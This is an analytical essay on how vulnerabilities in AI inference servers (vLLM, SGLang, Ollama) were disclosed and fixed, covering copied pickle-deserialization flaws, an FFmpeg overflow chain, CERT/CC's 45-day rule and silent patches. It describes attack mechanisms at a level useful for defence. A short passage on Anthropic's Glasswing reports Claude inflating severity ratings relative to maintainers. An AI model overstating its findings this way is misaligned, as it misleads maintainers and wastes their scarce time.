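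The fix for Modular's software was in public code for about five months before an advisory told users why they should upgrade. Oligo dates the fix to June 2025, and GitHub's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* (2025) appeared on 18 November, days after Oligo's report. MITRE had issued the CVE number, but the vendor, product and version fields in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) all read "n/a". GitHub's entry gave the package name and the affected releases, which scanners need.

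Meta and NVIDIA have security teams that issue CVE numbers themselves, which seems to have helped. Microsoft has such a team too, but Oligo found its research framework Sarathi-Serve still vulnerable. Research code may get less attention than products do, even though anyone can download and deploy it.

### Why a warning about one product misses the copies

A dependency scanner matches the names and version numbers of installed packages against vulnerability records. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) lists one package name, "vllm", and 32 version numbers. SGLang's package is called "sglang", so the scanner finds no match for it, even if the vulnerable lines are the same. A software bill of materials also misses the copied code, because it lists packages and a copied file isn't one. The comment "Adapted from vLLM" records where the code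 came from, but tools that work from package names don't read it.

People who sort warnings by product name miss copies in the same way. In the security tracker for Debian, a version of Linux, the page on Meta's flaw, *CVE-2024-50050*, has a single note: "NOT-FOR-US: Llama Stack". The decision was correct because Debian doesn't distribute Llama Stack, and with so many CVEs each year its team could hardly do otherwise. But handling the warning this way gives nobody a reason to check whether another program makes the same mistake.

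One alternative was to issue a CVE for pyzmq, which scanners can usually detect as a dependency. Every project that relied on pyzmq would then have had an alert, including a great many that never call the risky function. No upgrade could have cleared the alert, because pyzmq was working as intended. The maintainer's objection therefore seems right to me as a matter of record-keeping, though it leaves users of the copied code with no warning.

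Searching the code works better, because a search for ZeroMQ messages that go straight into pickle doesn't depend on the package's name. Oligo found the other projects by looking for this pattern. The search also returns many harmless results that someone has to review, since pickle is safe enough when a program reads only its own data. Orca Security, which sells cloud security tools, counted more than 20 uses of pickle's loading function in SGLang alone. Oligo recommends its own product, which raises an alarm when unpickling starts to execute commands. That would also detect copies of the flaw, but only after a hostile message had arrived.

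### Telling many makers at once

FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, has advice for flaws that affect several makers. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), written with a US government agency, calls makers at the same level of the supply chain "peer vendors". vLLM and SGLang are peers in this sense. The guidelines are voluntary, and the process they describe goes roughly like this:

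1. The finder reports the flaw to one maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Whoever receives the report works out which peers may have the same flaw and tells them privately. A coordinator is useful here because it already has contacts.
3. The makers agree on an embargo and a publication date, and each prepares a fix.
4. They publish together. If the code is unmodified, they use the same CVE number, so that customers can see it is one flaw.

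When a flaw affects too many software makers to be kept secret, FIRST suggests a limited public warning that gives the product, the worst possible effect and the date of the full advisory, without hinting at how an attack would work. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave users five days' notice of this kind in 2016.

The guidelines also warn that one maker's fix can reveal the same flaw in a peer's product. FIRST cites httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass settings to programs, as an example of what happens when peers don't talk to each other. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it repeatedly, but nobody investigated all the affected products until 2016, when that investigation led to 14 CVE numbers.

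ShadowMQ became public in stages. Meta's notice of October 2024 connected pickle with network sockets, six months before NVIDIA's bulletin and vLLM's advisory. Oligo's post on Meta's flaw, which it called the first in a series, said that several AI frameworks misused pyzmq in the same way. An attacker who read either the notice or the post had a good idea of what to look for. Oligo may have told the other makers early. GitHub reserved vLLM's CVE number on 17 March 2025, so the maintainers probably knew by then, but the public record doesn't show how long they had known. Oligo doesn't mention a coordinator.

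A single publication date would also have had drawbacks. Meta was ready in 11 days, while SGLang still had only partial fixes more than a year later, so waiting for the slowest project would have left Llama Stack's users uninformed for all that time. A coordinator could have set a common deadline and published then whether or not every project was ready, which is close to what CERT/CC later did with other SGLang flaws. CERT/CC acknowledges in its guide to the coordinator's role that disclosure to many parties is still a challenge for many organisations.

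Copied code makes the second step especially hard. A maintainer can often look up which projects depend on a package, but vLLM's maintainers had no list of people who had pasted its files into their own. The people who copied the code did know where it came from, so the easiest improvement is probably for any project with an "adapted from" comment to follow the security advisories of the project named there. FIRST similarly urges makers who build on someone else's code to stay close to the current version instead of picking out individual patches. Its example is an OpenSSL flaw that the maintainers fixed in June 2015 but recognised as a vulnerability only in May 2016. Makers who had taken the whole update were protected from the flaw 11 months before those who waited for a CVE.

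### Has anyone exploited it?

No public report describes an attack through any of the flaws in the table. Oligo recorded demonstrations against TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, and its warning about cryptocurrency miners refers to the attacks on Ray. CISA marked exploitation as "none" in all four CVE records, but it did so within about a day of each record's publication, when attackers had had little time to respond. A later estimate, the EPSS score for NVIDIA's flaw on 19 May 2026, put the chance of an attack in the following 30 days at 0.6%.

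Oligo also reported "thousands" of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. It identified them by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a program connects, which doesn't show what software is behind the socket or whether that software uses pickle. Oligo says some clearly belonged to working inference servers but gives no number.

The lack of reported attacks is fairly good evidence against a campaign on the scale of ShadowRay, since Oligo sells attack detection and would have had every reason to publicise one. It is weaker evidence against occasional break-ins. A malicious message to an internal queue doesn't pass through the web server that handles ordinary requests, so it probably doesn't appear in the log an operator would check first.

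Oligo advised operators to install the fixes, require authentication on ZeroMQ connections, and stop sockets from listening on every network the machine is on. In November 2025, Sarathi-Serve had no fix and SGLang had only a partial one, so their users depended on the other two measures. According to Orca, SGLang's developers added a new component with the same design on 5 November. CERT/CC published a warning about that component in March 2026.

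## vLLM: a flaw inherited from a video-decoding library

ShadowMQ spread because developers copied code into their own projects, but vLLM inherited half of a more dangerous flaw, CVE-2026-22778, from a package it installed. The package contained an old copy of a third-party video decoder, with a fault that an attacker could use to run commands on the server. vLLM has a security team and a written process, so the case is a fair test of how an organised project copes when part of the problem lies in code it doesn't control.

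### Two faults that needed each other

vLLM's own fault was an error message that gave away too much. When a user sends a picture that vLLM cannot read, the Python imaging library PIL raises an error. Its text includes the address in the server's memory where the picture sits, and vLLM passed that text back to the user. Operating systems put a program's data at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can corrupt memory but doesn't know where anything is will usually just crash the program. According to the description that GitHub supplied to NVD, the leak cut the number of addresses to guess from 4 billion to about eight.

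The memory-corruption flaw came from FFmpeg, a free set of tools for decoding video. vLLM reads videos with OpenCV, a computer vision library whose Python package includes its own copy of FFmpeg. When FFmpeg decodes a frame in the JPEG2000 format, it sets aside a large block of memory for brightness and smaller blocks for colour. A file can specify which channel is which, and the decoder applied this mapping without checking sizes. Brightness data could therefore be written to a colour block and overflow into the memory beside it.

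Red Hat, which ships vLLM inside several products, rated the combination Critical, scoring its severity at 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that an attacker needs no account and no help from a user, because the server fetches and decodes the video automatically. Only servers running a model that accepts video were at risk. But vLLM requires no login by default, and according to the project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack was feasible even where the operator had set an access key.

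The headline of OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* overstates the exposure. OX, which sells application security tools, cites more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month, but that figure includes repeated installations by automated systems, and many of the downloaded copies never serve a video model.

### Five months from the decoder to vLLM

FFmpeg's developers received a report of the decoder fault on 4 August 2025, and the fault became public on 8 September, according to *CVE-2025-9951* by the cloud security company Wiz. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists only FFmpeg before version 8.0 as affected, so a vLLM operator had no reason to read it. OpenCV's package uses its own copy of FFmpeg, which was still version 5.1, so upgrading the server's copy would not have helped.

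Operating system makers also had trouble fixing the flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that Ubuntu left three older releases unfixed because adapting the repair to them was "too intrusive". Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* still listed the FFmpeg packages in three releases as vulnerable.

A researcher using the name dan-sec-ops reported the combined attack to vLLM, according to the credits in *vLLM RCE in Video Processing*. The maintainers had the report by 9 January 2026, when GitHub reserved the CVE number, and published the advisory 24 days later, on 2 February. Both dates are in the flaw's record in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. A busy operator would not learn from the record's title, "vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error", that the whole server was at risk.

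Version 0.14.1 fixed both parts of the flaw by removing memory addresses from error messages and moving to a newer release of OpenCV. OX advised anyone who could not upgrade to switch off video models in the meantime. Red Hat decided that no available workaround met its standards for ease and stability.

In a notice, the Ohio Supercomputer Center, which runs shared machines for researchers, declared every older version of vLLM deprecated and told its users to load 0.14.1. A central administrator can do this once for everybody. Red Hat's customers had to wait for Red Hat to fix its own builds. The product data Red Hat supplied to NVD identifies each repaired build by a number that looks like a timestamp. If so, Red Hat built the fix for version 3.2 of its AI Inference Server on 27 February, 25 days after the advisory, and the fix for version 3.3 on 25 June.

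Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack. CISA's assessment of 3 February, preserved in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), listed exploitation as "none" but judged that attackers could automate it. Orca Security also knew of no confirmed attacks when it described the flaw, though it warned that a detailed technical account was already public. Both assessments are early, and a break-in on an unmonitored server could easily go unreported.

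### A fix that caused its own problems

The contributor rdwj (2026) explained in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that the newer OpenCV, version 4.13, stops vLLM from starting on machines set up to FIPS, the US federal standards for cryptography. The package contains an old copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, which fails a compulsory self-test. Operators of these machines could either keep the critical flaw or upgrade and have vLLM crash at startup. The alternative video library, PyAV, did not solve this because vLLM had stopped installing it by default over concerns about its licence.

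rdwj proposed in April 2026 that vLLM install OpenCV only for people who ask for video support, since most users run text models. One maintainer objected that vLLM still needed OpenCV to decode video. The proposal was still open in late May.

Also, not every newer OpenCV package appears to have contained a newer FFmpeg. The package released in early February, 4.13.0.92, still contained FFmpeg 5.1, although its build instructions called for 8.0.1. The document-processing project Unstructured stopped using the standard packages and built its own copy of OpenCV without FFmpeg, which removed 14 known flaws.

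The repair to the error messages was also incomplete. As of late May, other parts of vLLM, including the one that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, were still returning the raw error text with the memory address, according to a later advisory that GitLab reproduces. The maintainers had cleaned the messages only in particular places where vLLM sends responses, so any place they missed or added later still leaked the address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), published on 13 July, credits Kai Aizen of SnailSploit with the discovery and gives the remaining leak a severity of 5.3.

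### Who hears first

vLLM takes private reports through GitHub, and its vulnerability team sorts them into four severity levels. What happens next depends on the level, according to the policy published by vLLM. The team develops fixes for critical and high flaws in a private copy of the code and coordinates them with a group of outsiders who get early notice. It fixes moderate and low flaws in public, on the reasoning that these don't allow an attacker to run code or cause a significant data breach, and that public work gets the fix reviewed and adopted sooner. Examples of low severity include side channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and these often score below 4.0. The team can depart from the scheme, for instance if attacks have already begun.

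This is a sensible way to decide which fixes to keep private, but CVE-2026-22778 exposes a weakness in it. A leaked memory address is a moderate problem on its own, so the remaining leak that Aizen found would presumably qualify for a public fix. That fix would have been very useful to anyone who already had a way to corrupt vLLM's memory. The team would do better to rate such a leak by the attack it makes possible when combined with other flaws.

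Members of vLLM's early-notice group get a private email, typically a few days before a release. The group began with operating system distributors, but organisations that only use the software, such as banks, can also apply under a later version of the policy. The vLLM team decides on each applicant individually.

Operators remain responsible for some risks regardless of what the group is told, such as the missing login and, as in the ShadowMQ case, the network between vLLM's machines.

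The argument for early notice is that many organisations never install vLLM themselves. They get it inside a supplier's product and can't patch until the supplier does, so a few days' warning to one supplier may protect hundreds of customers, small ones included. But those outside the group have to wait until publication day. A company with a security department will probably find the policy and apply, while a university lab that installed vLLM with a single command probably won't. Admitting everyone wouldn't solve this, because each new member makes a leak more likely.

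Early notice doesn't seem to have achieved much in this case. Red Hat very probably knew about the flaw before 2 February. Sidhpurwala announced the early-notice group for vLLM's security team in 2025 from a Red Hat address and copied in a colleague there, Russell Bryant, who appears to be the "russellb" credited with coordinating this advisory. Red Hat's customers still seem to have waited until more than three weeks after 2 February for the first repaired builds, while anyone who had installed vLLM directly could upgrade on the day the advisory came out, if they saw it.

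The repairs were also less secret than the current policy promises for a critical flaw, though the policy may have been different in January. They went through three pull requests, or proposed code changes, in vLLM's public repository. They would have looked like a tidier error message and a routine library upgrade to an attacker who read them before the advisory, which offered only slight protection.

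A short public warning like the one OpenSSL's maintainers gave in 2016 would help people who aren't on the private list, because a small deployer could set aside an hour for the upgrade.

### More reports than maintainers can check

All of this relies on people reading reports, and AI has made reports very easy to produce. In an automated reply to new contributors, vLLM tells AI agents to reassess whether their submission is worthwhile and close it if not, or face an immediate ban. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they had time to write fixes.

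Anthropic has become one of the largest sources of such reports. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups a powerful model, Mythos, for finding flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed.

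Infosecurity Magazine compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and put the share fixed below 0.5%. The correct figure is 0.57%, but the comparison is unfair because Anthropic had reported only about one in seven of the findings, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

The number of fixes is also in dispute. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while VulnCheck's lower count includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". So about 400 of the 4,866 reports probably have a patch already.

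The choice of count matters most for the trend. VulnCheck's main finding was that only 15 fixes had arrived in two months. But its earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), recorded Anthropic's larger figure for September, so both measures can be compared over time.

| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
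| Reported, not marked fixed in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 421 | 629 |

Maintainers patched 208 flaws in that time, by Anthropic's count, which is far from the standstill VulnCheck described. The number of open reports still grew by about 2,800. The monthly pace is uncertain because patches take time and Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, but reports are clearly arriving much faster than fixes.

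Maintainers now do much of the checking. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of genuine flaws covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms examined, and it counts duplicates and bugs that a maintainer will not fix as genuine. Of the 5,087 reports sent, 3,225 went out without that examination. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 reports in a batch of 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess.

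Where Garrity could compare Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers', Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. In a project like vLLM, which handles only critical and high flaws privately, inflated ratings would take up the time of the people who can least spare it.

Checking each finding first seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws, verifies every result before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. But KIberblick has an interest in reporting a high rate, and 15 projects is a very small sample. Holding findings back also gives attackers time to find the same flaws, and other people seem to be finding them already. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, and the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more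 than 1,600 in November. However, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic.

None of the CVEs that Anthropic's dashboard listed on 2 November was in vLLM. Several were in libraries that read images, including ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR. Other programs build on these libraries, much as OpenCV builds on FFmpeg. A fix in such a library protects an AI server only after someone has rebuilt every package in between, which took nearly five months for FFmpeg's decoder.

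## SGLang: warnings published after maintainers did not respond

vLLM's maintainers handled the report of the video flaw in private and had a fixed version ready when they published. CERT/CC could not get that far with SGLang. Between March and July 2026 it published five notes on SGLang, covering 14 flaws. It had not managed to agree a fix with the maintainers for any of them, and none had a patch on the day its note came out.

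### Five notes in under five months

Eight of the 14 flaws involve unsafe deserialization, which also caused the ShadowMQ flaws that SGLang had only partly fixed. The table uses CERT/CC's latest revisions of the notes.

| Note | Flaws | What an attack needs | Patch and contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, VU#665416 | Three of unsafe deserialization | For two, network access and an optional mode switched on (image and video generation, or a split encoder); for the third, an operator who opens a hostile crash file | Version 0.5.10, added to the note on 7 April |
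| 20 April, VU#915947 | Code hidden in a model's chat template | An operator who loads a hostile model file, then a request to the reranking function | No patch, no response |
| 18 May, VU#777338 | Two of unsafe deserialization; one that lets strangers write files on the server | Network access and image and video generation; for one, also an option for custom output rules | No patch, no response |
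| 16 July, VU#326070 | One of unsafe deserialization | Network access and an optional backup system for very large models | No patch, no response |
| 30 July, VU#281278 | Three of remote code execution; one SSRF with file reading; one leak of keys; one theft of model weights | Varies by flaw; most need no login | No patch; "coordination attempts have been unsuccessful" |

Orca Security, which found two of the three March flaws, published a timeline of the attempts to reach the project. Its researcher Igor Stepansky reported them to the maintainers through GitHub and to CERT/CC on 4 February. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February, invited the maintainers to join it, and set 26 March as the publication date. It wrote to them directly on 17 February and then asked CISA for help. SGLang released version 0.5.9 on 23 February with the flaws still in it. In early March, CERT/CC researcher Christopher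 Cullen wrote a patch and submitted it through SGLang's GitHub page, but nobody replied.

Cullen's patch made the program accept connections only from the same machine unless the operator chose otherwise, which by itself stopped remote attacks. It also replaced pickle with msgpack, a format that carries data but no instructions. To keep older components working, the patched program still used pickle when a message was not valid msgpack, so Orca judged the switch to msgpack useless against a remote attacker without the connection limit.

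CERT/CC published its note on 12 March, two weeks earlier than planned. Version 0.5.10 came out on 5 April, according to the release list of SGLang (2026), and CERT/CC then revised its note to say that this version fixed the flaws. The maintainers had not responded to five weeks of private messages, but they fixed the flaws within four weeks of the public note.

The April flaw differs in that the attack arrives inside a model. A model file can include a chat template, a short text that sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. Templates can contain instructions, and SGLang processed them without a sandbox, which would have kept them from running arbitrary code. An attacker can publish a model with a hostile template, and after a deployer downloads it, an ordinary request to the reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance, triggers the attack. The Hacker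 News pointed out that the llama_cpp_python package had the same class of flaw in 2024 and that vLLM fixed its own late in 2025, so SGLang's maintainers had two public examples to check their code against. SGLang's flaw scored 9.8 for severity, compared with 6.5 for vLLM's.

In May it was unclear what conditions the attacks required. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) lists image and video generation as a requirement for all three. According to Antiproof, which found the flaws, one of them needs only an option that lets callers send their own function for adjusting the model's output. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. An operator who ran DeepSeek-R1 for text and read only CERT/CC's summary could have wrongly concluded that the note didn't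 apply. SGLang's maintainers could perhaps argue, as Anyscale did, that a feature for running callers' code is bound to run it, but CERT/CC's note records no statement from them.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (16 July 2026) describes a flaw that repeats the ShadowMQ design, an open message queue that unpickles whatever it receives. The note appeared eight months after Oligo's report on ShadowMQ.

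The six flaws of 30 July, which CERT/CC credits to one researcher, Apoorv Dayal, are more varied. One is a request forgery flaw like the one in the Ferry example. Another is in SGLang's partial repair of pickle, a restricted version that refuses a list of dangerous functions. The list was incomplete, so an attacker could get round it. Two more depend on which keys the operator has set. If only an administrator's key is set, the server gives out its keys through an information page, and if no keys are set, a stranger can make it transmit the whole model. Setting an ordinary access key would apparently prevent both, although CERT/CC's recommendations do not mention it.

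### The 45-day rule

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The rule took effect on 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also negotiates publication dates with makers that respond and ask to do so.

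CERT/CC does not set a shorter deadline because it thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and it doubts that less time would help. It also thinks that announcing a flaw needlessly, with no sign of attacks, may not serve public safety. It does not wait longer because other people find and publish flaws anyway, often with working attacks. It argues that without a responsible channel, the researchers and administrators who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force the maker to act.

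CERT/CC was somewhat flexible about timing in the SGLang cases. It told the maintainers on 2 April about the flaws in its May note, which it published 46 days later. It published the March note 31 days after opening that case. Orca, which found the March flaws, published its own account on 11 March, according to Antiproof. This may explain the early release, since there is little point in holding back a note on flaws that are already public.

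Other organisations chose different periods. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days, but the company may tell its own customers about a flaw during that time, so it has a reason to accept a long wait. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already using, on the reasoning that even if maintainers can't write a fix in a week, they can tell users to switch a service off or restrict access to it.

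CERT/CC cannot make anyone act within those 45 days. By its own description, its final authority covers coordination and what appears on its own website. A researcher who reports a flaw to CERT/CC can still publish it elsewhere at any time. CERT/CC sends software makers a list of questions and tells them their statements are "welcome". CISA sponsors the notes, but that gives them no legal force. The process did not oblige LMSYS, the non-profit that hosts SGLang, to reply, though EU law is beginning to place some duties on organisations that look after open-source projects.

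If a software maker does not respond, CERT/CC's procedure is to send a reminder, try to warn companies that build on the software, and publish. Warning those companies could matter a great deal for SGLang because, according to the project's description, Ray Serve, NVIDIA's Dynamo and others integrate it. The notes of May and 16 July list SGLang as the only affected vendor. CERT/CC may have warned others privately, but customers who received SGLang inside another product would not learn from the notes that they were affected.

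### Acting on a note that has no patch

All but one of the notes recommend restricting network access. This works well for four of the 14 flaws, which are in sockets that only SGLang's own processes need to use, so a firewall can block everyone else. In the March case, SGLang opened its image and video queue on every network the machine was on, regardless of the address the operator had set, so only a barrier outside the program would have helped.

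Most of the other flaws can be reached through the web interface that applications use, which must stay open to some users. A firewall keeps outsiders away from a company's chatbot, but it does not stop an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, from sending it a malicious image URL. The 30 July note has better advice for these flaws, which is to disable functions the deployer does not use. For example, a company that never replaces a model's weights while the server is running can block requests to do so.

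Operators may also be more exposed than they think. CERT/CC says the queue described in its May note accepts connections from every network by default. Antiproof says that the code accepts connections only from the local machine by default, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changes this to all networks. Whichever account is correct, someone who followed the guide would have a server open to all networks.

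Both July notes also recommend setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to "false" in one of SGLang's source files. IPC normally stands for inter-process communication, the messages that parts of a program send each other. The setting fits the flaw of 16 July, but it fits the six flaws of 30 July much less well, since CERT/CC describes them as involving image addresses, model loading, leaked keys and requests from outside. CERT/CC does not say which of the six the setting affects, and an operator who changed only this setting would probably still be exposed to most of them.

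Operators may not need to edit the file, because SGLang documents the values defined there as environment variables that they can set when starting the server. A variable set in the startup instructions also stays in place when SGLang is reinstalled or upgraded, which overwrites changes made to its files.

For the April flaw, CERT/CC offered only one remedy, which was to change the source code to replace the ordinary template processor with a sandboxed one. An engineer could do this quickly but would then have to maintain a private version of SGLang and reapply the change after every upgrade until the project adopted it. A university lab running the standard Docker image is unlikely to do that, but it could avoid model files from publishers it doesn't know, a precaution CERT/CC's note doesn't mention.

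Deployers first have to find out that a note exists. The machine-readable version of the 16 July note has an empty product list, so dependency scanners can't use it and have to rely on other databases. A standard paragraph in it describes such notes as a "limited advisory" that mainly identifies vendors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15971* (2026), which covers one of the flaws that CERT/CC described on 30 July, lists SGLang up to version 0.5.15 as affected. SGLang had released 0.5.16 on 25 July, five days before CERT/CC wrote that no patches were available. That release may contain an unannounced fix, but more likely 0.5.15 was the newest version that anyone had examined. Deployers who upgrade to 0.5.16 because of this entry may therefore still be vulnerable.

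### The maintainers' side

In its note of 30 July, CERT/CC reports that coordination had failed, but also that the maintainers "have begun addressing pickle deserialization vulnerabilities" by rewriting parts of SGLang to use msgpack. In a note two weeks earlier, it had written that the maintainers had "made strides", while also recording no response from them.

The statements are compatible because the work was public. The note of 16 July links to a discussion of the rewrite on SGLang's GitHub page, which anyone can read without hearing from a maintainer. The evidence suggests that SGLang's developers accepted that pickle was a problem and were working on it, but did not take part in a private process with an outside coordinator. At the end of July the work was unfinished, and pickle was still on by default.

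The maintainers have not given CERT/CC any statement explaining their silence, so the reasons can only be guessed. Unlike Ferry, which a lone volunteer looks after, SGLang released 13 versions between Orca's first report and the last CERT/CC note, held a two-day conference in San Francisco in November, and offers consulting to companies. The description on its package page lists an email address for business enquiries and sponsorship but none for security reports. Orca noted that different people look after the two components with the March network flaws, and perhaps nobody is responsible for answering for the whole project. Reports may also have been lost among the poor ones that AI tools now produce.

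Other finders had the same experience. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025), on an SGLang flaw from September 2025, says the vendor "did not respond in any way". GitLab's *CVE-2026-7669* (2026), on a flaw from May 2026, contains the same sentence. The wording looks like a stock phrase, and neither entry gives dates of contact, so the timelines from Orca and Antiproof are better evidence.

SGLang's fixes since July are harder to establish. The project released seven versions between 8 August and 30 October, but its package page does not list the flaws they fixed. CERT/CC has confirmed a fix only for the three March flaws. Snyk still listed version 0.5.13, released in June, as affected by the May queue flaw. Wiz says that the project eventually merged an outside contributor's fix for the April flaw, and marks one of the six flaws from 30 July as fixed in a table of related flaws. Neither entry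 is strong evidence, because Wiz generates such pages with AI, and its entry on the April flaw attributes the fix to CERT/CC, which still says there is none.

Until a maintainer confirms whether the project has repaired the flaw, deployers have two conflicting accounts to work from. CERT/CC has been advising them since its April note to edit the source code, which is unnecessary after an upgrade if Wiz is right. If Wiz is wrong, its readers may believe they are safe when they upgrade.

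### Whether to publish or wait

In the SGLang cases, CERT/CC had no date for a fix that would have justified waiting to publish, and others were already able to find the flaws independently. Antiproof found one of the March flaws on its own and reported it to the maintainers on 10 March, five weeks after Orca's report and a day before Orca published. An attacker could have found it too.

The notes could help attackers while defenders have no patch. CERT/CC named the components and the conditions, but this probably saved a competent attacker very little time, because SGLang's code is public and anyone who knew about ShadowMQ could search it for pickle. Orca and Antiproof went much further and published detailed demonstration code, and Orca itself wrote that turning the March flaws into a usable attack would take minimal effort. Publishing that code is harder to defend, since an operator deciding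 which port to close does not need it.

Publication seems to have prompted the maintainers to act once, when they fixed the March flaws 24 days after the note, following 36 days of silence. The timing may be a coincidence, because the project was regularly releasing new versions. The release that fixed the March flaws did not fix the May flaws, which Antiproof had reported 26 days earlier, and CERT/CC has not confirmed any fix in response to the later notes.

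The benefit to deployers is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues found that very few operators of open Ollama servers upgraded even when a fixed version was available. Even fewer will reconfigure a network or edit a source file. The notes help organisations that have someone to read them, such as companies with a security team and suppliers that build on SGLang. These organisations may serve a large share of SGLang's users.

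NEAR AI, which sells access to AI models, has since reported a break-in. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to take over one of the company's inference servers, then reached an older internal system and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also got into 18 customers' AI agents, including their chat histories, and two customers' access keys were exposed in logs.

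NEAR AI's servers used confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from whoever operates the machine. This did not protect the requests, because SGLang ran inside the shielded area and had to read them to answer them. The company said the attacker could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including confidential ones.

The Block does not say which flaw the attacker used, so the CERT/CC notes may have no bearing on the case. If it was a flaw described in the notes, the warning had been public for at least three months and NEAR AI could have acted on it. NEAR AI says it has patched all its inference servers, so some fix existed by then, whether from SGLang or from NEAR AI's own engineers.

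On balance, CERT/CC was right to publish, and by July it could reasonably have published sooner. When it argues that a shorter deadline would not help, it assumes that the developers are working towards the deadline. After three notes without a reply, waiting the full 45 days mostly gave attackers more time to find the flaws while operators knew nothing about them. However, SGLang's developers did make repairs without replying, so developers who stay silent may still use the time. That could justify allowing two or three weeks for the later notes.

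Keeping the notes up to date after publication would help more than changing the deadline. CERT/CC revised the March note when a fix came out, so operators could stop relying on workarounds. For the other 11 flaws, the notes from April to July still list no patch as of December 2026, though at least seven newer versions of SGLang have come out and may contain one.

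## Ollama: a fix released without a security notice

CERT/CC's notes told SGLang's users about flaws that had no patch. In February 2026, by contrast, Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that let strangers read the server's memory, but they released the fix in an ordinary update without saying that it closed a security hole. Operators found out in May from the company that had discovered the flaw.

### How a model file exposed the server's memory

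Users can add a model to Ollama by uploading a file in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights after a header describing them. The header includes the number of values in each block of weights. Ollama can convert these values to a different precision during import, usually to make the model smaller.

Before version 0.17.1, the conversion code used the count in the header without checking it against the amount of data in the file. If the count was too high, the code read past the end of the data and saved whatever came next in the server's memory as part of the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's upload function to send the model to another machine. Ollama requires no login, so anyone who could reach the server could do this.

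Cyera, which sells data security products, found the flaw (CVE-2026-7482, severity score 9.1) and called it Bleeding Llama. Ollama is written in Go, which normally halts a program before it reads beyond its data. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that Go has an optional package without this protection, and that Ollama used it only in the code containing the flaw.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people were using a model on the same server, and the stolen memory contained users' messages, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and the machine's environment variables, where operators often keep access keys. If programmers had connected a coding assistant to the server, the memory could also include their source code. An attacker can't choose which data the attack returns, but can repeat it to get more.

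### Nine weeks without a notice

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February and got its first reply, with a proposed fix, on 25 February. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) dates the release of version 0.17.1, which contains the fix, to 24 February, while *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates it to 25 February. On 26 February, after the fix had been released without a security notice, Cyera's researcher suggested publishing a GitHub advisory and warned that users would not otherwise realise that the update was urgent.

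*Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a page on Repo One, the US Defense Department's software repository, reproduces Ollama's release notes. The notes for version 0.17.1 list support for a new family of models, web search, and better memory use in one of Ollama's engines, but nothing about security.

Ollama asked Cyera to request the CVE number itself. Cyera applied to MITRE on 2 March and followed up on 26 March. A month later it still had no number, so it went to Echo, another organisation that can issue them, and Echo issued one in two days. Cyera says the record appeared on 1 May, though its timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that did not exist. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives 4 May. By either date, scanners that work from CVE records had no record to match for more than nine weeks after the fix.

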